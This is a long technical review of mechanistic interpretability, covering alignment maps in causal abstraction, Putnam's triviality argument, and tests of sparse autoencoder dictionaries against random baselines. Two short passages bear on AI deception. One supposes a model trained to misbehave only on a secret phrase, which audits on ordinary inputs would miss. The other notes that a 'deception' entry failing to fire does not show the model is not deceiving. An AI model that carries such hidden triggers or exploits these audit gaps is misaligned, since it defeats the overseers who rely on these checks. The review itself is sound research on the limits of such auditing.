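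Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. But with random weights, all four reached a perfect score under a non-linear map. After full training, the two smaller models still had not learned the task but could be aligned with the algorithm. Their scores were lower than before training, and Sutter and colleagues suspect this is because the models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

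The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced, and a linear map came close only at the end. The linear map's score followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the eight-layer map's.

Failing to find a map is also weak evidence that an algorithm doesn't fit. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed level between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly fell. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit. They also repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model. In one, they found no good map even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect they hadn't trained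 the map well enough.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Nobody knew which algorithm the trained networks in these experiments used, so Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow a chosen one. The task involved three pairs of objects. P, Q and R are each true when the corresponding pair matches, and the network had to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)". One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, then checks whether at least one is true. The other, And-Or, computes Q and "P or R", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input, so observing a network's behaviour without intervening can't show which one it uses.

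| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | almost as high |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

The scores come from the second layer, where training had placed the chosen algorithm's variables. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored higher in both networks, but with non-linear maps the two algorithms scored almost the same. This is the clearest evidence that flexible maps make the test less informative. Even with a linear map, a wrong algorithm in the table can score 75 percent, so a score well above chance isn't enough to show that a network runs the proposed algorithm.

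### The algorithm that stayed near 50 percent

One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Its score stayed at about 50 percent under the identity, linear and non-linear maps, although the theorem seems to imply a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had discarded the identity of the first object, which would violate the second assumption. They compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two that were the same, so the details of the objects were still there. But those details were hard to separate, because inputs for which both pairs gave the same results had very similar activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations for such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with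 0.015 for inputs whose results differed.

The map also seemed too small to fit the full set of swaps. When it was trained on all of them, it never scored above 55 percent, even on the swaps it was trained on. When it was trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99 percent on those. Cover's theorem describes the same loss of fit in linear classifiers as a dataset grows.

Reversible networks learned the maps well for the algorithms that check pairs and for indirect object identification, but not for the algorithm that copies the first object. This failure has caused some confusion about the result as a whole. Geiger and colleagues write that the maps were strikingly difficult to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them, which is true only of the copying algorithm.

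### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, s₁ to s₄, in four seconds, while a traffic light goes red, green, red, green. If we define "red" as "s₁ or s₃" and "green" as "s₂ or s₄", the rock has implemented the traffic light. In 1992, John Searle reached the related conclusion that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) summarises it. On that view, a system computes something only relative to an observer who interprets its states.

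The natural reply is that a traffic light would also have done the right thing in other circumstances, for example if a pedestrian had pressed the button. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives both this reply and Putnam's answer, which is that someone free to define states however they like, including as long lists joined by "or", can match the behaviour in those other circumstances too. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore proposed the stricter requirement that the system divide into parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

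Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument. The networks in it pass counterfactual tests, since each swap is such a test, and each variable has its own place in the activations after the map has rewritten them. Causal requirements therefore don't solve Putnam's problem if the parts can be defined in any way.

The network still differs from the rock. Putnam's relabelling gives nobody any control over the rock, but a person with the right alignment map could set a variable of the algorithm and get the predicted answer from the network. Geiger and colleagues find nothing wrong with such a map if control is the only standard.

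### Accepting the theorem and asking for more

In their reply of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think a minimal notion of implementation is useful, under which a network implements an algorithm if at least one map, of any kind, makes the swaps agree. Under that notion, nearly every network that solves a task implements nearly every algorithm for it. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour.

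Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the equality task. One part, D₁, holds the result for the left pair, and another, D₂, holds the final answer. No part holds the result for the right pair alone, but a map can construct it, because the right pair match exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. Under this map, to change only the result for the left pair, a researcher must set D₁ and also replace the rule that produces D₂. Many people would hesitate to say that this circuit checks the two pairs separately, and Geiger and colleagues trace that hesitation to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

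In their view, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in new situations. This matters because we see only a small sample of its behaviour, we may want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no exact boundary. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does it by checking each pair, she should also manage with arrows once she can tell up from down, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. If she fails, the variable that seemed to represent "same" did so only for a limited set of objects.

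The toy network's map makes no such predictions. A fifth input, such as AC, would add eight new codes, and the existing entries don't determine what those codes should stand for. Sutter and colleagues similarly describe their own proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

They also tested the reply in an experiment. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training data. When the test used names absent from that data, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the fully trained one, where the linear map did reasonably well. Their discussion describes this more broadly as a failure to generalise, but the detailed results show the failure only for the untrained model. The experiment supports the reply, since new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that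 hadn't, even with a non-linear map. However, it is a single experiment on one model, and it doesn't show that new inputs can also separate two algorithms that both solve the task.

### What different limits would rule out

The usual definitions already place some limits on the mapping. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists two of them: each part of the system may belong to only one variable, and every value of a variable must be reachable. The toy network's mapping satisfies both, so ruling it out requires a stricter limit. Researchers who use probes have argued for years about how complex a probe may be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, have not settled the question.

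Requiring a linear map would have ruled out both copying algorithms in the toy network. The activations for AB and BA are only 0.1 apart, so swapping any component between them moves AB's activation by at most 0.1. Its first number stays close to −1 and the network still outputs "no", whereas copy-first and copy-second both predict "yes". A linear map would still allow an algorithm that computes the answer and then outputs it, which describes that layer fairly well.

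However, a linear map would miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, as in the onion representation. Linear maps aren't always simple either. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 numbers per activation, and Sutter and colleagues assigned half of the rewritten numbers to the variable. Choosing those 512 dimensions means setting 512 × 512, or 262,144, independent numbers. This may be why the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take those scores as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

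**Description length.** Another option is to penalize a map for its complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to send it. Suppose a colleague has the network but doesn't know what the algorithm would answer in 10,000 swaps. Sending the answers one by one takes 10,000 bits. In the equality network, a linear map that assigns eight of the 16 dimensions to a variable has 8 × 8 = 64 independent numbers. At 16 bits each, the map takes about 1,000 bits to send, so it saves about 9,000 bits if it predicts the answers correctly. A table like the one for the toy network saves nothing, because it has to contain every answer.

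This limit excludes lookup tables, but it may not exclude a compact non-linear map. A map with 5,000 numbers takes 80,000 bits to describe, which is too many for 10,000 swaps but few for the 1.28 million in the equality experiment. If such a map worked on an untrained network, it could pass. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses description length against Putnam, but it counts only outputs that are independent of one another. Each state of a wall largely determines the next, so relabelling those states adds nothing to the count. That argument doesn't apply to the theorem about networks, because networks do give different answers to different inputs.

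A researcher can also run the procedure on a network with random weights and disregard any kind of map that does equally well there. This would exclude the eight-layer maps for Pythia, but it doesn't identify which algorithm a trained network uses. The experiment with And-Or and And-Or-And suggests that a network trained to solve the same task with the rival algorithm would be a better baseline for that.

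In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a representation whose coordinates are grouped into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that changing coordinates within blocks, or moving them around while keeping track of which concept they belong to, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other change breaks at least one. For example, take two bits and replace the first with a number that records whether they differ. The instruction "set the first bit to 0" then becomes "copy the second number into the first", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. If researchers required every intervention to set fixed values, they could exclude the invented variable in Geiger and colleagues' circuit. But the proof assumes that someone has already matched the blocks to concepts correctly, so it can't justify that matching.

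*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Salhan and Voudouris, would use theory from outside the network to restrict the maps, allowing only those that fit known rules of language. In one of their Turkish examples, the "n" of "sen" changes to "ŋ" before "ge", giving "seŋge". If a model represents this rule, suppressing the relevant feature should produce "senge". This prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, but the rule limits the algorithm more than the map, since a sufficiently flexible map could be fitted to a linguist's rule as easily as to any other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues instead look to the theory of causal inference, which they argue specifies what makes a mapping valid and which data or assumptions it needs.

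**Comparing models with each other.** Sun and Toneva (2026) regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, they test whether two models share an algorithm without proposing what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations resemble the other model's, up to a linear transformation, as closely as they resemble those of the model they came from. A score of 1 means that the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

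The method was tested on 600 small transformers that check whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to 10. The transformers followed six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with each other and only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, although all the models were at least 96 percent accurate. The method could have failed this test, since the right grouping was known in advance. But it relies on linear similarity and doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

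**Held-out inputs.** The remaining limit, which Geiger and colleagues point to in their reply, is that the map can be tested on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The map for the untrained Pythia model still worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, so the researcher has to choose a difference that matters. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

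No finite set of tests can settle the question completely. For any model that an algorithm describes correctly on inputs 1 to n, there is another model that behaves identically on those inputs but departs from the algorithm on input n + 1, as a comment on the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase could be an example. The results of every swap between ordinary inputs might match a harmless algorithm's predictions, and an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have no reason to include it in the held-out inputs.

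## One meaning per neuron, then one meaning per dictionary entry

An auditor who examines a model also has to describe in words what its parts represent, which is much easier if each part has a single meaning. Researchers first hoped to find single meanings in neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that such neurons are rare in large language models, and pointed out that it is reasonable to expect them only in some layers. Suppose someone multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and builds the inverse into the next layer's weights. The model's answers stay the same, but each position in the layer's list of activations now holds a mixture of the old values. In a layer where this is possible, there is no reason to expect one position to mean anything by itself. The positions matter only if some step, such as setting negative values to zero, treats each of them separately.

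Some neurons have several meanings, but the superposition hypothesis preserved the idea of single meanings by proposing that they could belong to directions that don't line up with any neuron. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders learn. Templeton and colleagues extended the work to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with a dictionary of 34 million entries.

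The new claim is harder to refute than the old one. Training fixes a network's neurons, so a neuron with two meanings is a clear counterexample to the old one. But researchers choose a dictionary's size, its training data and how many entries can be active at once, and they can blame any of these choices for a bad entry. They can also explain missing entries. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah wrote that a dictionary with 13 million entries had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features. The rarest might be impossible to find. If so, an auditor can't infer from a missing entry that the model lacks the feature.

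### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, the broad entry remains but stops firing on some specific cases because narrower entries fire instead.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example of both in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and looked for entries that detect a text's first letters. The table shows what percentage of the inputs with each beginning made an entry fire.

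| Dictionary size | Entry | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 entries, the "a" entry misses about three quarters of the inputs that begin with "ab", but someone who tested it only on "ah" would conclude that it worked perfectly.

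Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. To put numbers on it, suppose a model stores "pet" at (1, 0, 0), "dog" at (0, 1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 0, 1). A text about a pet dog produces (1, 1, 0), and one about a pet cat produces (1, 0, 1). If the dictionary has room for only one entry, the best direction is proportional to (2, 1, 1), which fires on both texts. With two entries, one can lie along (1, 1, 0) and the other along (1, 0, 1). These rebuild both texts exactly, but neither fires on pets in general. A third entry would let the dictionary separate "pet", "dog" and "cat", but each text would then need two active entries instead of one. Because training discourages active entries, it may keep the combined ones even when there is room for all three.

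A dictionary can also split one feature into several entries that fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026) call this sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, they found one entry that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two entries' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations usually made the same next word, "aim", more likely. But on a set of test texts, the entries fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together, so someone who monitored only one of them would miss most of the places where the other is active.

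By 2025, Leask and colleagues were asking whether sparse autoencoders find a standard set of units. Such a set would have to be unique (every run finds the same units), complete (none is missing) and atomic (none can be divided further). Zhang and Wang report that Leask and colleagues found evidence against all three properties, using methods that included moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes and training a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. Even dictionaries of the same size can differ between training runs.

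### Six entries or nine

In an example from Smith, a model's inputs are red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares, and the model represents colour and shape separately. Six dictionary entries are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a larger dictionary may instead learn nine, one for each combination.

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. If each colour and each shape has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle". The six-entry dictionary needs two active entries with coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. The nine-entry dictionary needs one entry along the diagonal between those directions, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Many autoencoders are trained to keep the sum of the coefficients small, which pushes them towards the nine-entry dictionary, even though its entries no longer show that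 the model handles colour separately from shape.

The claim that each entry has one meaning fits both dictionaries, because "red circle" is as clear a label as "red". Testing them on a new combination could tell them apart. If the training data contain no green squares, the dictionary with six entries can still rebuild one as "green" plus "square". A dictionary with one entry for each of the other eight combinations can't do so exactly, because each entry would add some other colour or shape, and a standard sparse autoencoder doesn't allow the negative coefficients needed to cancel it.

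Filus and Pokuciński (2026) point out in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is also no agreed way to measure whether an entry has one meaning. An existing score for image models uses a separate network to measure the similarity between images that activate an entry. The score depends heavily on which network is used. CLIP gives higher scores than DINOv3, partly because almost any two images are fairly similar in CLIP's embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3's.

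Their alternative, which doesn't need the second network, takes pairs of images that activate an entry and compares the full sets of entries active on each, dividing the number of shared entries by the number active on either image. They expect an entry for bird wings, for example, to usually fire alongside entries for beaks and feathers. But for the coloured shapes, this measure would give the nine-entry dictionary the higher score. Two red images with the same shape share both active entries and score 1, while two with different shapes share one entry out of three and score 1/3. If all shapes are equally common, "red" averages about 0.56. "Red circle" always fires alone, so it scores 1. The measure therefore lowers a feature's score for appearing in varied contexts, even though we would expect a general concept to do so.

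### Socrates or Los Angeles

Researchers usually test dictionary entries for language models by labelling them. A language model reads texts that activate an entry and writes a short descriptive label. A judge, often the same model, then uses the label to predict how the entry will respond to new texts. In Zhang and Wang's version, the judge must rank three texts by how strongly they activate the entry. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. With the labels they tested, the judge got it right slightly more than 60 percent of the time.

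A label can predict an entry's behaviour well even if the entry has more than one meaning. Zhang and Wang give the example of an imaginary entry that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. The label "Socrates" would fail on texts about Los Angeles, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict the entry's behaviour perfectly. They acknowledge that testing a label's predictions doesn't determine how many concepts the entry has. If labels can be any length, any list of triggers can count as one meaning.

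Whether an entry has one meaning or several depends on which concepts we treat as single. "Parent" means "mother or father", and "dog" covers greyhounds, poodles and hundreds of other breeds, so we can't settle the question by forbidding the word "or". Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts with a stated level of detail. Nobody has a complete set of this kind for a real language model.

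A practical alternative is to limit the length of the label before testing it, so that an entry counts as having one meaning only if a description of, say, 15 words predicts its behaviour to a stated accuracy. Zhang and Wang tested the effect of length on 2,240 entries from 28 dictionaries, asking for labels of at most 15, 30 or 60 words. The labels averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, and the judge ranked 57.3, 58.9 and 60.2 percent of the sets correctly. Longer labels helped a little, so reports of the score should include the limit.

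The small improvement doesn't rule out hidden second meanings. The labels were only about 50% longer, and the labelling model was given only the 20 texts that activated each entry most strongly. If those texts all mentioned Socrates, the model had no evidence that the entry also responded to Los Angeles, however long the label could be.

Zhang and Wang also found that labels worked slightly less well for the quarter of entries that account for the largest share of activation, with 61.8 percent of rankings correct compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. Averages over a whole dictionary can hide this gap, and these entries matter most when researchers use a dictionary to explain a model's answers. But the gap may not be general, because in dictionaries for three larger Qwen3 models it appeared in only 42 to 50 percent of cases, about what chance would produce.

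### Specificity and sensitivity

Labeling an entry with a concept implies two predictions. Anthropic's July 2024 update defines specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the entry fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the entry fires when the concept is present. Researchers can estimate specificity by reading texts that activate the entry, but sensitivity is harder to measure because they first have to find texts about the concept without using the entry.

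A dictionary entry can have high specificity but low sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages concern neuroscience, and an entry labelled "neuroscience" fires on 20 passages, 19 of them about neuroscience. Its specificity is 19/20, or 95 percent, but its sensitivity is 19/100, or 19 percent. Of the 9,980 passages where it doesn't fire, 81 are about neuroscience, or 0.8 percent, compared with 1 percent of all passages. The entry's firing is therefore strong evidence that the concept is present, but its failure to fire is very weak evidence that the concept is absent. An auditor who concludes that a model isn't thinking about deception because a "deception" entry doesn't fire needs evidence that the entry has high sensitivity.

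Anthropic measured sensitivity for concepts it had used to showcase a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. They dropped the Golden Gate Bridge because too few passages concerned it, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. All three entries failed to fire on most of the passages where their concept was present, even when the rating was high. For example, the brain science entry didn't fire anywhere in a passage rated 10 about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing back.

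Some entries were more sensitive, but they often meant something else. The entry that fired on the most brain science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whatever the subject. The best case was an entry for the history of tourist attractions. Among passages about tourist attractions, it fired on all those rated 9 or 10, but not on all those rated slightly lower.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that several entries together might represent a broad concept. They found another entry that fires near the word "brain" where the showcased entry is often inactive. A group of entries might therefore have the sensitivity that a single one lacks, but the researchers could not account for all the clear instances of a concept this way. The group also needs a limit on its size and a test on passages that weren't used to choose it, because with enough narrow entries someone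 could assemble a group to fit almost any set of passages.

Specificity is easier to check in artificial data, where the concepts are known. Zhang and Wang generated data from 128 concepts and trained 210 small autoencoders on them. For each entry, they identified the concept most reliably present when the entry fired, then tested that match on new data. A score of 1 meant the concept was always present when the entry fired, and 0 meant it was present no more often than usual. The average score was about 0.1. These autoencoders are far smaller than those used on language models, but the result shows that sparse training alone doesn't guarantee entries with one meaning, even when the data consist of separate concepts.

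### What a theory of atomic features predicts

Peng and colleagues, who also proved the limits on linear reading, have tried to replace the loose idea of a single meaning with a theory that makes predictions. They start from the formula of Elhage and colleagues, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and call the features atoms. They also assume that at most K atoms are present at once, that the coefficients are positive, and that the directions differ enough for the coefficients to be recovered.

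Under certain conditions, this set can be proved unique. No other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly while allowing fewer entries to be active at once, and any dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

The nine-entry dictionary for coloured shapes needs only one active entry where the six-entry dictionary needs two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the strengths of features to vary. In the example, every red is equally red and every circle equally circular. If an image could have "red" at strength 2 and "circle" at strength 1, no multiple of the "red circle" entry would rebuild it. The theorem also requires every combination of K features to occur, and no shape in the example is both red and blue. Real text will often violate this condition too, so the theorem is only a guide to what might happen.

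A second theorem implies that dictionaries too small to include every atom should still recover the most common ones, as long as training comes close to the best possible reconstruction and allows the right number of active entries. A third extends this to broad features with narrower ones beneath them. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

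| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many entries in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all five larger ones |
| Dictionaries trained on different data share many entries | 26–59% had matches, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and their narrower versions | For first letters, places and species, detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 entries |

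These predictions contradicted the common view that entries are unstable and only get narrower as dictionaries grow. The third implies that a broad entry lost through splitting should come back in a larger dictionary, as the "a" entry does in the earlier table. By Lakatos's standard, this revision is better than saying that some entries have one meaning, because it predicts something new.

However, the return of the "a" entry doesn't show that a larger dictionary alone brings lost entries back. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active entries per text in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest, so dictionary size and the number of active entries changed together. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the entry no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active entries, which fits the pet example.

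The word "many" also makes the first two predictions hard to refute. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered is proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 entries, or less than 2 percent. A result of 5 percent would have been consistent with the theorem, although few people would have called it a success.

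Some results would still count against the theory. Matches between dictionaries could become rarer as both grew, rare features could persist more reliably than common ones, or broad entries could stay missing from very large dictionaries that allowed plenty of active entries. In these experiments, matches did not become rarer, and more common features were more likely to persist. But a defender could always respond to an unfavorable result by saying that the dictionary was too small or had the wrong limit on active entries. To rule out that response, researchers would have to state the size, the limit and the expected share of matches before training.

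The theory also has an explanation for entries with several meanings. In the 4,096-entry Gemini dictionary, one entry fires on mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Peng and colleagues call such a mixture a molecule and find separate entries for its parts in the 131,072-entry dictionary. But they use the larger dictionary's entries as stand-ins for the true atoms, and some of these entries may also be mixtures. No entry with several meanings can refute the theory if a larger dictionary might always divide it.

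Peng and colleagues tested only the final outputs of embedding models and suggest testing activations inside language models next. An audit would rely on those activations, so these results don't yet support one.

### Stability within one dictionary

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use "stability" to mean that the entries of one dictionary differ enough that no two combinations of them could produce the same activation, whereas Peng and colleagues use it to mean that the same entries turn up in different dictionaries. If at most K entries are active at once, they do differ enough if the largest overlap between any two is below 1/(2K − 1), the same kind of limit that Bhalla and colleagues used for capturing a manifold. The limit is again 1/3 with two active entries, and 1/99, or about 0.01, with 50.

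Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition for every pair of entries and every activation, so Hu and colleagues report the highest quantile at which it holds. A score of 98 percent means the condition holds once the most extreme 2 percent of overlaps are excluded. In a dictionary of 16,384 entries, that excludes about 2.7 million pairs, so a high score doesn't provide the theorem's full guarantee.

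They pair stability with fidelity, an R² that measures how well the entries rebuild the activations. An earlier paper, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reported perfect fidelity for neurons but only 0.5 percent stability. Existing dictionaries averaged 68.2 percent stability, with an R² of only 0.49. The later paper introduces an autoencoder in which an entry becomes active only when its response passes a learned positive or negative threshold. The autoencoder's stability was above 98 percent in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

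The low score for neurons depends on how Hu and colleagues measure overlap. Measured by ordinary angles, the axes for different neurons are perpendicular, so their overlap is 0 and they would score perfectly. Hu and colleagues reject ordinary angles because an invertible change of coordinates can alter them without altering the model's behaviour, and they use a measure derived from the representations instead. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that a stability score is meaningful only together with the measure used to compute it.

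Both dictionaries of coloured shapes also pass the stability test. The entries in the six-entry dictionary are perpendicular, so their overlap is 0, below the limit of 1/3. In the nine-entry dictionary, "red circle" and "red square" have an overlap of 0.5, but only one entry is active at a time, so the limit is 1. Since both dictionaries have perfect fidelity too, two researchers could each report ideal scores for the same model while listing different features. The first prediction of Peng and colleagues is designed to detect this kind of disagreement.

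Hu and colleagues describe stability as necessary for a single meaning but not sufficient, because an entry may be easy to distinguish from the others and still not match any human concept. In their experiments, the correlation between stability and human judgements of single meaning was 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of autoencoder. Within individual models it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93, so a stability score predicts those judgements better in some models than in others.

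They then compared the entries with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using a set of basic concepts. For each concept, they searched all layers for the entry that best picked out its words. A single entry almost completely recovered only about 1 percent of the concepts, and most concepts needed more than six entries. Combinations of entries matched the concepts much better than single entries did, and the improvement didn't depend on how many layers the entries came from. Repeating the search with random groups of words would be a stricter check, because a search through many combinations can fit a group that has no meaning. If the result holds for concepts such as deception, an auditor who looks for a single entry representing the whole concept will usually not find one, even in a model that represents the concept well.

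## Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A dictionary can rebuild activations well and have entries with good labels without having found the features the model uses. To interpret a good score, researchers need to compare it with the score of a dictionary that has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing ordinary ones on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

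### Recovering known features

They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries and about 20 active per activation, so a perfect dictionary was possible. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries. For example, TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest responses to each activation, while BatchTopK limits the total across a batch, so the number can vary between activations.

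When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features.

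In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in about three in a million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that rare adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it. An auditor therefore can't take good reconstruction as evidence that a dictionary covers rare features.

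The features in this experiment occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues also used a benchmark with correlated features. On that benchmark, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries explained almost the same share of the variance (90 and 89 percent), but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest dictionary entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

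### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which dictionary entries fire and how strongly. Its decoder holds the entries' directions and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Each baseline restricts one of these parts.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
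|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every entry's direction | When each entry fires, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point | The direction within that limit, and the whole encoder |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that score how well an activation suits each entry | The threshold for firing, and every entry's direction |

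Each dictionary had 73,728 entries and was trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The probing test used a classifier fitted to a single entry, the one that best separated texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

For the editing test, they replaced some of the entries' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries:

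| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored a sample of dictionary entries by how well each entry's label predicted which texts activate it. In their summary, the baselines nearly match trained dictionaries on this measure of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every test.

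### How random the baselines are

An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still change considerably in training. It can consist of 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction that training finds useful. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen entry can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, roughly 30 times the chance level. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any entry can reach a given feature's exact direction is below 1 in 10^315, but an entry can be useful without an exact match. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Even at 0.95, an entry can have a similarity of about 0.3 with a direction found in training.

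The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a baseline, because its encoder can still learn when entries fire, and labelling and probing depend only on that. The frozen encoder is a stricter comparison for those two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its entries had label scores above 0.7, whereas the trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

Similar editing scores can also be misleading, because an edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5 for leaving every other fact intact. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary.

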